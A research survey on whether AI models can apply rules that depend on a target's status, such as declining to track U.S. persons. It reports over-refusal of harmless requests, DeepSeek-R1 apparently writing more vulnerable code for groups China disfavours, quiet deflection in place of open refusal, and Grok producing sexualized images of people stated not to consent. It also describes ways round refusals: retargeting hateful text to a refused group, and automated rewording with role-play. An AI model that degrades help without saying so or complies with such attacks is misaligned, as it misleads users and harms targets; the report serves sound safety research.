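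Models that answer questions about pictures can also treat groups unevenly. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six older models refused to describe people in images. Qwen2-VL refused to describe 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused to describe 64.7% of Asian people and 49.1% of Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, so an average over all six would not describe any of them accurately.

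### Getting around an uneven refusal

If a model refuses a request about one target but helps with another, users can also exploit the difference to get around the refusal. Khorramrouz and Levy took hateful text that Llama had written about one group, such as Taoists, and asked the same model to adapt it to a group it had refused to attack, such as Jews. Two people each judged 500 of these attempts and counted 94% and 85% as successes. They disagreed mostly over cases in which the model changed the target but also made the text milder.

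The trick would work less well for the analyst's request. Someone could turn hateful text about Taoists into hateful text about Jews with a few changes, but a record of the foreign official's movements contains nothing about where an American went. A program written to track the official, however, could track an American without changes.

Khorramrouz and Levy conclude that safeguards should judge a request by its content and intent rather than by the group it mentions. That makes sense for hateful text, which is harmful whoever it is about. It isn't enough for an agency that may lawfully track a foreign official but not an American, because the two requests may have the same content and intent.

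### DeepSeek and the groups that China bans

A model can also treat people differently without refusing anything. The US security company CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The researchers gave it 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase in the system prompt that described whom the code was for, such as a financial institution "based in Tibet". They tried 121 versions of the phrase and ran each task five times.

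The group in these tests is the one the code would serve, so it isn't a target and may not be the user. The method is the same, though, because the tests change only an identity that is irrelevant to the task.

When the prompt contained no politically sensitive phrase, 19% of the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote was vulnerable to attack. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always wrote it.

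The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries* cites an earlier account of the research from the Washington Post, which gives a higher baseline flaw rate of about 23%. That account also reports that the model refused 61% of requests for projects linked to the terrorist group Islamic State, and that more than 42% of the code it wrote for them was flawed. Most people would want a model to refuse all of these requests, but it helped with 39% of them, often with flawed code.

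Before these tests, people had worried "largely without evidence" that a model might write worse code for groups its government dislikes, according to Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who is quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. The new evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. A language model graded the code, and its grades were correct for 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person also graded. CrowdStrike chose to highlight the Tibetan example out of 121 versions, so the typical effect is probably smaller. The company also sells security products, although that doesn't make its numbers wrong.

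CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and that this affected the code it wrote. The company admits it doesn't have enough information to know.

A count of refusals would record the flawed code as help. A model could similarly agree to compile the foreign official's movements but leave out half the places he visited, and the analyst might never notice. Anyone testing a target-dependent rule therefore needs to score how good the help is, as well as whether the model gives it.

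R1 sometimes refused even when its written reasoning suggested it would comply. In these cases, the reasoning included a note that Falun Gong was sensitive, a decision to concentrate on the technical question and a detailed plan for the code, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. The researchers ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusal must have come from the model itself.

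### Grok and people who haven't consented

Consent is harder to establish than nationality, since a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to how it is used. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X got xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The results included at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

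*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's January 14 announcement of two limits. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user. X would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

The second limit seems to depend on where the user is. If so, it doesn't protect a woman in a country that bans such images from a user in a country that allows them, even though she is the one who needs protection. X had a practical reason to use the user's location, because a company usually has some idea where its users are but no idea where the person in a photograph lives.

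Nine reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, and the results appeared in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They invented stories in which the person in the picture was a friend, colleague or stranger who hadn't consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the figures:

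| | Mid-January | Late January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Prompts that produced sexualized images | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in mid-January, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. The lower rate in late January might reflect a change at xAI, but with so few prompts, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

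These figures reflect badly on Grok because the reporters told it the fact that should have stopped it, so it didn't have to infer anything. When Grok didn't produce the requested image, it often gave a generic error, sent a picture of somebody else or didn't reply. It described a request as inappropriate only seven times, so some of its apparent refusals may have had nothing to do with consent.

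Still, the test can't show whether the reporters' statements made any difference, because they didn't also send the same photographs with a note that the person had agreed. This also makes it hard to interpret the results for ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which declined every prompt Reuters tried on them. They may have responded to the missing consent, or they may refuse to make such pictures of any real person. The outcome is good either way, but only the first explanation would be evidence that a model can apply a rule that depends on the target's status.

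Grok may treat pictures of men and women differently. When a reporter at The Verge uploaded pictures of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes, it did. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* is rightly cautious about whether Grok has stopped doing this to women. ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026) says the change for women applies only "in some cases". If the difference is real, Grok was protecting some people and not others under a policy whose published wording covers all "real people".

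### Why a bias test can't show whether a model would follow a rule

A large unintended difference shows that a model picks up on identity and that its answers depend on it. This doesn't mean the model could follow an explicit rule, because the differences in its answers may not match the distinctions in the rule. For example, FISA's definition of U.S. persons includes Mexicans with green cards, but a model that has learned to be careful about insults to Mexicans hasn't learned which of them have green cards. Recognizing a target also doesn't guarantee consistent treatment, since DeepSeek-R1 named Falun Gong as sensitive and still wrote code for it more than half the time.

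A small difference between a model's responses to different targets is no more informative than a large one. When nobody has given a model a rule about nationality, it should usually ignore nationality. That doesn't show it would fail to follow such a rule, just as a shop assistant who serves everyone alike can still check customers' ages when the law requires it.

The measured differences are also tiny compared with the one a rule requires. A model that followed the rule perfectly would refuse 100% of restricted requests about Americans and 0% of the same requests about permitted foreign targets, a difference of 100 points. PowerBench found average differences of less than 2 points, and even a bias ten times as large would fall far short.

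The background refusal rate matters more for how much a rule has to change. Suppose a model starts out refusing 25% of tracking requests, whoever the target is, which is close to the rate for PowerBench's control requests once they named nationalities. In 1,000 counterfactual pairs, it would commit 750 misses and 250 false alarms. If the developer then adds a rule protecting Americans, and the model obeys it perfectly for Americans but otherwise behaves as before, the misses disappear but all 250 false alarms remain. To remove those, the developer also has to teach the model to help with requests about other targets that it used to refuse.

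A direct test would send the model the same pairs of requests three times, first with no rule, then with a rule that protects only Americans, and then with a rule that protects only, say, French citizens. If the model follows instructions, it should refuse requests about Americans under the first rule and requests about French citizens under the second. If it refuses requests about French citizens under both rules, it is probably acting on a habit from training. The reversed rule doesn't have to be one that anyone would use. To test whether a model spares schools, for example, a tester could describe the same building as a school and as a warehouse, and include a rule that protects only warehouses.

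Such a test should use the system prompt and reasoning setting that the model will have in practice, since both can change how often it refuses. It should also include many requests. If a model refuses all 300 requests about protected targets, the tester can be about 95% confident that its miss rate on similar requests is below 1%, because a model with a 1% miss rate would have only a 5% chance of refusing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a standard a developer might want for missile strikes, the model would have to refuse about 3,000 requests without a miss.

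## How can such a rule be trained into a model?

Developers can write the analyst's rule in the system prompt, train a model on examples of it, reward the model for applying it correctly, or leave the decision to a guard model. Researchers have tried all of these on other rules, such as which subjects a company's chatbot may discuss or which database columns an employee may see. None of their reported results covers a rule that depends on the target's nationality, jurisdiction or protected status, so they are only a rough guide to how well the analyst's rule would work.

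### A written rule in the system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest place to put the rule, and recent models follow a single written rule well. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, invented 30 companies and put each one's rules, about 29 on average, in a chatbot's system prompt. Five models made mistakes 2.4% to 4.2% of the time when a request involved only one rule, and 15.9% to 49.3% of the time when it involved several. GPT-5.5 did best and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst.

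The researchers looked for combinations of rules likely to cause trouble, so these error rates don't reflect everyday use. When a language model simply wrote requests from the list of rules, two test models got only 4.0% of them wrong. But the automatic grader missed 30% of the mistakes that people found.

The analyst's rule requires the model to decline to track Americans, help with foreigners, and ask about people whose status it doesn't know. Seven of the nine models in the full test did worst on requests where the chatbot had to check something before answering, which is similar to having to ask about someone's status. When Liu and colleagues wrote such requests to tempt a chatbot into answering too early, 55% of the responses were wrong. Chatbots also had trouble when they could disclose some details but not others, a situation the model would face if a list of people included a few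 Americans.

Models may be better at allowing permitted requests than at refusing forbidden ones. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 5,920 requests to test rules about what an organization's model may and may not do. Seven leading models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly, but refused only 13% to 40% of the forbidden requests designed to get past the rules. An honest analyst might disguise a request unintentionally, for example by pasting in a table of card payments without mentioning that he is tracking someone.

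Adding more legal detail to the prompt may not help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that legal language alone made some small models refuse more harmless requests.

### Matched examples and access rights

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the behavior a developer wants. For the analyst's rule, the natural examples are counterfactual pairs of requests where the model declines one and helps with the other.

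The closest published experiment varied the user instead of the target. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) took thousands of questions about databases and gave the person asking one of four roles. One role could see everything and the others could see only certain tables or columns, so the same question could be allowed for one role and forbidden for another. Ordinary software determined whether a question was allowed by checking which columns it needed. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on a roughly even mix of allowed and forbidden questions. Each model had to reply with either a working database query or "Access Denied".

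The better of the two, Mistral-7B, improved a great deal:

| Mistral-7B | Forbidden questions it refused | Refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt only | 56.1% | 64.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 92.9% | 93.6% |
| After fine-tuning, on a second set of databases | 80.7% | 56.2% |

The last row gives reason to doubt how far such training carries over. On the second set of databases, training Mistral worked less well than leaving it untrained and having a second model check each query against the user's permissions before the query ran. The two-model arrangement refused 86.9% of the forbidden questions, and 76.9% of its refusals were correct.

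Longer policies made every method less accurate. The fine-tuned Mistral's F1 score, which combines the two measures in the table, fell from 0.77 with short policies to 0.55 with long ones. FISA's definition of a U.S. person is fairly short, but the NSA's targeting procedures are longer.

A rule based on the target's nationality is also harder to apply than one based on the user's role. The prompt told the model the user's role, which a company can usually establish from a login. The target doesn't log in, so their nationality can't be established that way. Klisura and colleagues also point out that their permissions were clear-cut, while real organizations' rules are often incomplete or ambiguous.

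An agency would also need some rules about users, because an analyst with a court order may track an American whom a colleague without one may not. *Permit* (2026) argues that fine-tuning a model separately for each policy becomes impractical when permissions have many levels. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activity to fit the user's permissions while it answers, without any training. For court orders, it would probably be simpler for ordinary software to check whether one exists and tell the model the result.

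### Training on many rules at once

If a developer fine-tunes a model on one rule, a change in the law means more training. The alternative is to train the model to follow whatever rules the system prompt contains. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, developed an early version of this, in four steps:

1. They sorted about 40,000 prompts by the kinds of risky content involved, such as violence or privacy violations.
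2. They paired each prompt with four sets of rules. Some sets allowed all the risky content in the prompt, and others allowed none of it.
3. They collected several answers under each set of rules and scored them. An answer received a large penalty for forbidden content, a medium one for not addressing the request, and a small one for risky content that the rules allowed.
4. They trained the model to imitate the better answers, and then to prefer them to the worse ones.

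The small penalty in step 3 trains the model to include risky content only when the answer needs it. The medium penalty discourages needless refusals.

Llama 3.1 8B gave answers that were both helpful and within the rules 23.7% of the time when the rules were only in its prompt, and 52.0% of the time after training. But the share of answers that were helpful but broke the rules also rose, from 2.0% to 5.2%. When the rules involved kinds of risk left out of the training, 42.8% of the trained model's answers were helpful and within the rules, and 8.0% were helpful but broke them. For the analyst's rule, this would mean many fewer false alarms but more misses.

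The rules in this experiment mostly concerned content. One set, for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, banned stories about alcohol. That set depended on who would read the stories, not on whom an action would affect.

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, 2026) built on this work. Their model scores an answer against a set of rules, and a developer can use the scores as rewards when training another model. To make the scores depend on the rules, they took real conversations and added new rules, some of which made an acceptable answer unacceptable. The reward model's F1 score was 94.6% on a test derived from Zhang and colleagues' work and 75.8% on DynaBench, a harder test with long, unfamiliar policies.

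One of their checks is relevant to writing target-dependent rules. They took conversations that broke a particular rule, and the model judged 84% of them unsafe. When they deleted the rule, the model still judged about 72% unsafe. When they replaced the rule with a statement that the content was allowed, the share fell to about 14%.

A developer who writes only "do not track U.S. persons" may therefore leave the model reluctant to track anyone. The rule would probably work better if the developer added that the model may track people who aren't U.S. persons, and under what conditions.

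The choice of reward also affects which mistakes the trained model makes. Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to follow the rules of a language-learning service. When their own model supplied the reward, the trained model scored 0.83 for safety and 4.7 for helpfulness. When an ordinary Llama model supplied the reward, it scored 0.93 for safety but only 3.0 for helpfulness. A language school might prefer the first version, but an agency that cares most about avoiding misses might prefer the second.

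### Teaching a model to reason from the rule

A model that learns only from examples has to work out the rule behind them, and it may settle on something simpler. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that training models directly to refuse made them rely on superficial shortcuts. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text of the rules as well:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
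2. It gives the model test prompts together with the relevant rules. The model writes out its reasoning, citing the rules, and then answers. A second model, which also sees the rules, filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the rest, so that the model learns to recall the rules and reason from them.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts, and the second model scores its answers against the rules.

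Suppose a model trained this way is asked to sort a permanent resident's card payments. It might reason that the result would be a location history and that FISA's definition includes permanent residents, so it should decline. If it got the case wrong, a developer could look for the faulty step in its written reasoning, although that reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined the answer.

OpenAI reported that o1, an early reasoning model, was better than GPT-4o and two competitors at resisting attempts to get around its rules, and refused fewer harmless requests. Those tests involved requests that are harmful whoever the target is. The method has since spread to work such as *PolicyAlign* (2026), in which a teacher model that sees a policy trains a student that doesn't. But training may not remove everything the model learned earlier, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty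 Remains* (2026) attributes some unsafe behavior to the base model.

Rules can also stay in the prompt, where they are easier to change, and the model can reason about them there. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on sets of rules for five kinds of work, such as writing children's stories. An answer that broke any safety rule scored zero. GPT-5-chat scored 82.1%, and most models scored below 65%. The researchers then had Qwen3-14B think first about being helpful, then about safety, and finally about all the rules together, which raised its score from 51.0% to 62.9%.

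Reasoning helped with access rights too. When Klisura and colleagues stopped GPT-4o-mini from reasoning before it decided, its F1 score fell from 0.83 to 0.74.

### Guard models that read a policy

A guard model can apply the rule without any change to the main model. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced two guards that anyone can download, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. A developer supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the guard reasons about whether the text breaks the policy.

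OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the two models were 46.3% and 43.6% accurate, respectively, when they had to apply several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy, so these figures can be much lower than its accuracy on a single policy. For example, a model that was right about each of five policies 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right about 47% of the time. On two simpler tests, both models had F1 scores of about 80% or slightly more.

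OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better. An agency that needs to enforce one rule for years might prefer to train one, though it would need new examples whenever the rule changed. The guards can also be slow, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its own version checks.

Not every guard that accepts a policy will follow it. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that one widely used type, Qwen3Guard-Gen, reads the policy but keeps its own fixed categories of harm. *SingGuard* (2026) tested what happens when the supplied policy disagrees with a guard's usual judgment:

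| Usual judgment | Judgment under the supplied policy | Accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | Accuracy of SingGuard's best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52% | 76% |
| Safe | Safe | 94% | 92% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 74% | 72% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38% | 57% |

The analyst's rule often belongs in the last row, because sorting someone's card payments is normally harmless and is forbidden only because the cardholder is American. The best version, which its developers built to follow changing policies, caught only 57% of such cases.

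Training on a variety of policies seems to help. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a guard model trained on user-defined policies and tested on rules it hadn't seen. Jiang and colleagues list its F1 score on DynaBench as 73.1%, compared with 66.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

### A training set for one rule

Suppose a developer wants a model to follow the rule "do not build a location history of a U.S. person". The developer must first make the rule precise enough to label examples. They might use FISA's full definition of a U.S. person, and define a location history as any list of three or more dated places where someone has been. They must also choose the thresholds at which the model should decline or ask.

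The next step is to invent several thousand people, each with a citizenship, an immigration status, a home and a current location. Ordinary software can apply the definition to each record, as it did for the database questions, so the correct label never depends on a model's guess about who is American. A language model can then write requests that reveal some facts about each person and leave out others.

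The set needs at least six kinds of example:

| Kind of example | Request | Right response | What the model may learn without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Sort Mr. Adeyemi's card payments by time and add each shop's address. He has a green card in one version and a student visa in the other. | Decline the first and do the second | To refuse all such requests, or none |
| Unknown status | The same request, with only his name | Ask what the user knows about his status | To guess from his name |
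| Mixed group | Map the movements of 12 phones, 2 of which belong to Americans | Map 10 and leave out 2 | To let one person decide the answer for all 12 |
| Status revealed halfway | Build a timeline from 80 emails. The 41st contains a scan of the man's US passport. | Stop and explain why | To decide once, at the start |
| Protected target, allowed action | Summarize an American scientist's published papers | Help | To refuse anything about Americans |
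| Unprotected target, action forbidden for another reason | Track the user's French ex-wife, who is hiding from him | Decline | To treat "foreign" as permission |

*Matched pairs* teach the distinction itself, but only if the pairs vary enough. Suppose the set has 500 requests about U.S. persons and 500 about other people, and the words "American" or "US citizen" appear in 475 of the first group and 25 of the second. A model that refuses any request containing those words will be right 95% of the time. But it will agree to track a green-card holder in Chicago and refuse to track a Swiss accountant who works for American Express.

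The developer can remove this shortcut by making the words equally common in both groups. Some of the unprotected people could be married to Americans or work for American companies. Some of the protected people could be described as "born in Ohio" or "naturalized in 2015", without the word "American". The shortcut would then give the right answer only half the time.

Each pair should also differ only in the target's status. If requests about foreigners sound more official, the model may learn to respond to the tone rather than the status. In the study of scientific misconduct, more than a quarter of a language model's rewrites failed a similar test.

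*Unknown cases* should continue after the model asks its question. In some, the user produces a passport, and in others he says "I don't know" or "just do it". Without these continuations, the model might learn that any reply will do. The set should also include people whose status is clear enough that the model doesn't need to ask. Otherwise it may ask about everyone, which would be safe but very irritating to users.

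In *mixed groups*, a location history of an unprotected person can also reveal where a protected person was. If the foreign official had dinner with the same American consultant on five evenings in Geneva, an accurate history of the official's movements also gives five dated locations for the consultant. That meets the developer's definition of a location history, even though nobody asked for the consultant's. The model could keep the official's dinners and leave out his companion entirely, not just the name. The developer would have to write examples like this deliberately, because a process that labels each person separately would mark the official as unprotected and miss the problem.

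*Status revealed halfway* needs long conversations in which the target's status comes up at different points. If it always comes up in the first message, the training won't teach the model to keep checking for it. When the target turns out to be American, the model should stop immediately, without finishing the timeline or repeating the part already done. NSA analysts have trouble with this too. Some examples should reverse the situation, so that a supposed American turns out to be Canadian. Otherwise the model may learn to stop at any mention of nationality.

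Including *allowed actions* in the training set keeps the model from learning to refuse too broadly. Martorell and colleagues found that models in PowerBench that refused more requests of one kind also tended to refuse more of the others, including requests that shifted no power. This suggests that willingness to refuse is partly a general trait of a model. Training a model to refuse requests involving Americans' location histories could also make it more likely to refuse those involving Americans' flight bookings, unless the training set contains plenty of allowed flight bookings.

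*Other forbidden actions* are easy to forget because the rule doesn't mention them. But if the model should help track every foreigner in the training data, the training could weaken its existing refusal to help stalkers.

The developer can use the same set for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the penalties to reflect how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The scorer also needs to judge how helpful the answers are, or the model may learn to give vague answers instead of refusing. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

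### The conflict with equal treatment

Developers also train models not to treat people differently because of where they come from. Anthropic (2023) published a list of training principles, one of which favors the response that best respects "universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". In this kind of training, a model picks whichever of two answers better fits the principle, and the developer trains on those choices. OpenAI's *Model Spec* has rules headed "Uphold fairness" and "Protect people's privacy", according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

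A model that helps track a Nigerian but not an American seems to violate both developers' principles. Models connect singling people out by origin with discrimination. In an example from *Blind Refusal* (2026), a user wanted to send fake "all clear" reports to a landlord who had told tenants to watch a Somali family. GPT-5.4 Nano declined to help with the reports, but pointed out that the landlord was singling out "a protected class".

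This caution can also interfere with legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues gave a Llama model rules for a public prosecutor's office that allowed it to discuss bias in how criminals choose victims. When asked why the victims in a case were all male college students of color, the model refused to answer because the answer could help someone "discriminate against a particular group". A model that responds this way might also refuse the analyst's request about the foreign official just because it mentions his nationality.

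The two kinds of training can also contradict each other. Suppose a developer trains a model on 5,000 pairs in which nationality shouldn't change the answer and 500 in which it should. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two sets, the model is trained to treat similar requests in contradictory ways and will probably follow the majority. If the prompts in the 500 pairs include the written rule and those in the 5,000 don't, the model can learn both behaviors.

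One view is that the rule is a legal classification like many others. Consulates, border officers and tax offices treat people differently according to citizenship or residence, and few people would call that prejudice. FISA's definition doesn't mention ethnicity or religion, and it protects a permanent resident from Lagos just as it does someone born in Ohio. A government's power to arrest and prosecute the people who live in its country is also a reason to restrain it more strictly at home. On this view, fairness means giving the same answer about any two people with the same legal status.

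The opposing view is that the training teaches a model that some people's privacy matters less. The model would train on thousands of examples in which it protects an American and helps track a foreigner, and it might carry that preference into conversations where no such law applies. The rule could also treat Americans unequally, since a model that guesses who is American from names will more often mistake Americans with foreign-sounding names for foreigners.

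The first view is right about the rule as Congress wrote it, but it holds in practice only if the model has correct information about people's status. If the model has to guess, its results can depend on ethnicity even though the law ignores it. This is a strong reason to take status from records wherever possible, and to measure misses separately for Americans of different backgrounds. None of the experiments on these methods measured whether the training would also make a model give less weight to foreigners' interests in general. A developer could test this by sending the model counterfactual pairs without any rule, before and after the training.

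The broader objection, that foreigners deserve the same privacy, is to the law itself, so no training method can answer it.

The developers' documents suggest two ways to reduce the conflict. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* gives reasons for the behavior it asks for, although the company warns that training may not always produce that behavior. A developer could also explain in the training data that the rule comes from a law limiting one government's powers and doesn't rank people by importance. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how AI treats them and why, so they can question it. The foreign official can't question a decision he never hears about, but if the developer published the rule, other people could question it for him.

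Rules that protect groups other than Americans are useful for testing a model, and would also help in training it. The training set could include the same invented people under several such rules and under no rule. The model would then be less likely to learn to treat Americans as special, and more likely to use the rule it has been given.

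## Does a trained rule hold in cases the training did not cover?

Suppose a developer trains a model on several thousand invented people, and the model then applies the rule about U.S. persons almost perfectly to new people invented in the same way. Real requests will still differ from the training examples in at least six ways:

| New case | Example |
|---|---|
| Unseen group or country | The foreigners in training were Nigerian, Swiss and French, and the target is Bolivian. |
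| Another language | The training was in English, and the analyst writes in Arabic. |
| Indirect reference | The request is about "the man who won last year's marathon". |
| Long conversation | The request comes 200 messages after the fact that makes it forbidden. |
| Agent working through tools | The model searches databases and saves files by itself. |
| Status learned late | An immigration record turns up when the timeline is half finished. |

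Most of the relevant experiments trained models to refuse other things, or to misbehave on cue, so they are only an indirect guide.

### Groups and countries outside the training set

How hard it is for a model to handle a new group depends on whether the rule protects that group. If the rule protects U.S. persons and the target is Bolivian, the model only has to recognize that he isn't American. If the rule also protects nationals, as OpenAI's Pentagon clause does, a model trained on examples of citizens and green-card holders has to extend the rule to someone from American Samoa. If the developer rewrites the rule to protect French citizens, the model has to protect people it was previously trained to help track.

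No published study seems to have trained a model to protect some groups and then tested it on others. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit, found that models strongly protect racial and religious groups, sometimes refusing even harmless prompts that mention them. The same models fail to block attacks on disabled people at substantially higher rates. This hints that protection doesn't spread easily from one group to another, since the difference should otherwise be small. The audit attributes the difference to gaps in the training data, which is plausible, but developers don't publish enough about that data for anyone else to check.

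Training can tie a model's behavior to who a described person is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave three medical models one bias each so that other researchers could practice finding them. One model favored a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. The patient resembles a target because the question describes the patient but someone else asks it. To measure each bias, Wang and colleagues compared cases that mention the attribute with matched cases that don't. Adding patients from groups outside the training set would test whether the biases transfer.

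### Refusals spread more easily than distinctions

A model that has learned to refuse one kind of request often starts refusing related ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B, a small model, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer other political questions. When they trained it only on refusals, its refusal rate for manipulation rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also refused 74% of a standard set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 2%.

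In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 harmless requests, each written as a counterpart to a harmful one on the same topic. They then tested the model on 1,539 pairs from another source, with different subtopics:

| On new pairs | Without the harmless counterparts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (false alarms) | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (misses) | 8.1% | 12.3% |

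The improvement carried over to new subtopics, which makes this the most encouraging result for the developer's matched pairs. But the pairs differed in the user's intent, and a request to sort card payments looks the same whether or not the cardholder is American.

In 1,000 such pairs, training on the counterparts would prevent about 288 false alarms and cause about 42 extra misses. That is an improvement if a miss is less than seven times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the extra training does more harm than good.

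*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) suggests that refusals spread because a model that learns to refuse a toxic prompt also becomes more likely to refuse prompts it processes in a similar way. The chance of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10% partway through training. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found an odd connection when it traced the influence of a single training example in which the model refused to write "a story about murdering a warthog". The example appeared to push the model toward refusing requests that characterize religious and ethnic groups.

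A model probably processes two requests in very similar ways if they differ only in the target's nationality. Unless it is trained on many examples of both, I expect its refusals of requests that target Americans to spread to requests that target foreigners before they spread to any others.

### Another language

Language affects refusal even without special training, although Martorell and colleagues found that the differences between languages largely cancel out across models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a distinction between countries holds after translation.

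The study has a factorial design, which means that the researchers wrote a request for every combination of several features. An ordinary citizen asks for help with a lawful, peaceful political activity, and the requests vary in four ways:

- the citizen wants to organize other people, for example in a petition or strike, or only to write about the issue alone;
- the citizen supports or opposes the government's policy;
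- the activity takes place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place;
- the policy is one of 18, such as the minimum wage or voter identification.

That makes 216 requests (2 × 2 × 3 × 18). Versions set in different countries differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Another 12 requests concerned nonpolitical activities, such as a book drive for a library, to check whether models avoid helping people organize in general. The researchers sent the requests to ten models in English, then sent a Chinese version to the four leading Chinese models among them (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6).

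In English, those four models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about foreign democracies and 29% of those about invented places. The low rate for invented places shows that the models were reacting to China, not to any named location. They refused 60% of requests to organize people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. Even when the citizen supported the government, organizing raised refusals from 24% to 54%.

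The two effects held up very differently in Chinese:

| Difference in refusal rates, in percentage points | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| China compared with a foreign democracy | 62 | 18 |
| The same, counting evasive answers as refusals | 62 | 32 |
| Organizing compared with expressing an opinion | 27 | 29 |

The models' caution about collective action carried over almost unchanged, but the boundary between countries became much weaker. Some of the difference between countries now appeared as deflection, such as sending people to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Counting those answers brings the gap back to only about half its original size.

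Country generalized worst of the features, which is a problem for a rule about nationality or jurisdiction. The reason may be that a request written in Chinese already suggests China, so naming a French city has less effect. If so, a model might also treat a request in English as a sign that the target is American.

The study can't show how well a rule trained in English works in Chinese, because nobody outside the companies knows how they trained these models, or in which language. The average also combines very different results. In English, the gap between China and foreign democracies was 79 points for DeepSeek and 38 for Doubao, and DeepSeek showed almost no extra caution about organizing. American models showed a similar pattern for no obvious reason, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none about foreign democracies.

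AI reviewers scored the answers. People who independently labeled a sample of 480 found a similar gap between China and foreign democracies (77% compared with 22%).

### Recognizing a category and acting on it

The same researchers asked the Chinese models to label whether each request involved organizing, instead of carrying it out. Three of the models correctly labeled 95% of the requests to express an opinion and almost 100% of the requests to organize. Yet they had refused about a fifth of the requests they labeled as involving no organizing. The labels were in Chinese and the refusals in English, which may explain some of the mismatch. The fourth model, Doubao, usually refused even to label a request about organizing in China.

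A developer therefore can't test the analyst's rule just by asking the model who is American.

A model that refuses a request may still comply when the request is reworded. For a separate set of 144 requests, an automated program rewrote each one that a model had refused, making up to 64 attempts. The Chinese models then helped with 74.5% of the requests they had refused in English. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 8.3% in English and 31.9% in Chinese. For DeepSeek, it was 87.5% in English, 57.6% in Chinese and 26.6% in French. The program used tricks such as role-play, so these rates are higher than ordinary rewording would produce. But they suggest that how firmly a model refuses in one language is a poor guide to how firmly it refuses in another.

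### A cue that spreads beyond its purpose

Developers often describe the setting in the prompt to make a model more useful, but this can unintentionally change which requests it refuses. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, for example, a line introducing the user as legal counsel to a supreme court made three of the four small models refuse harmless requests more often.

Averaging the study's results over its five topics gives these refusal rates:

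| Model | French, without → with the line | German, without → with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% → 46% | 16% → 52% |
| Apertus 8B | 2% → 25% | 2% → 4% |
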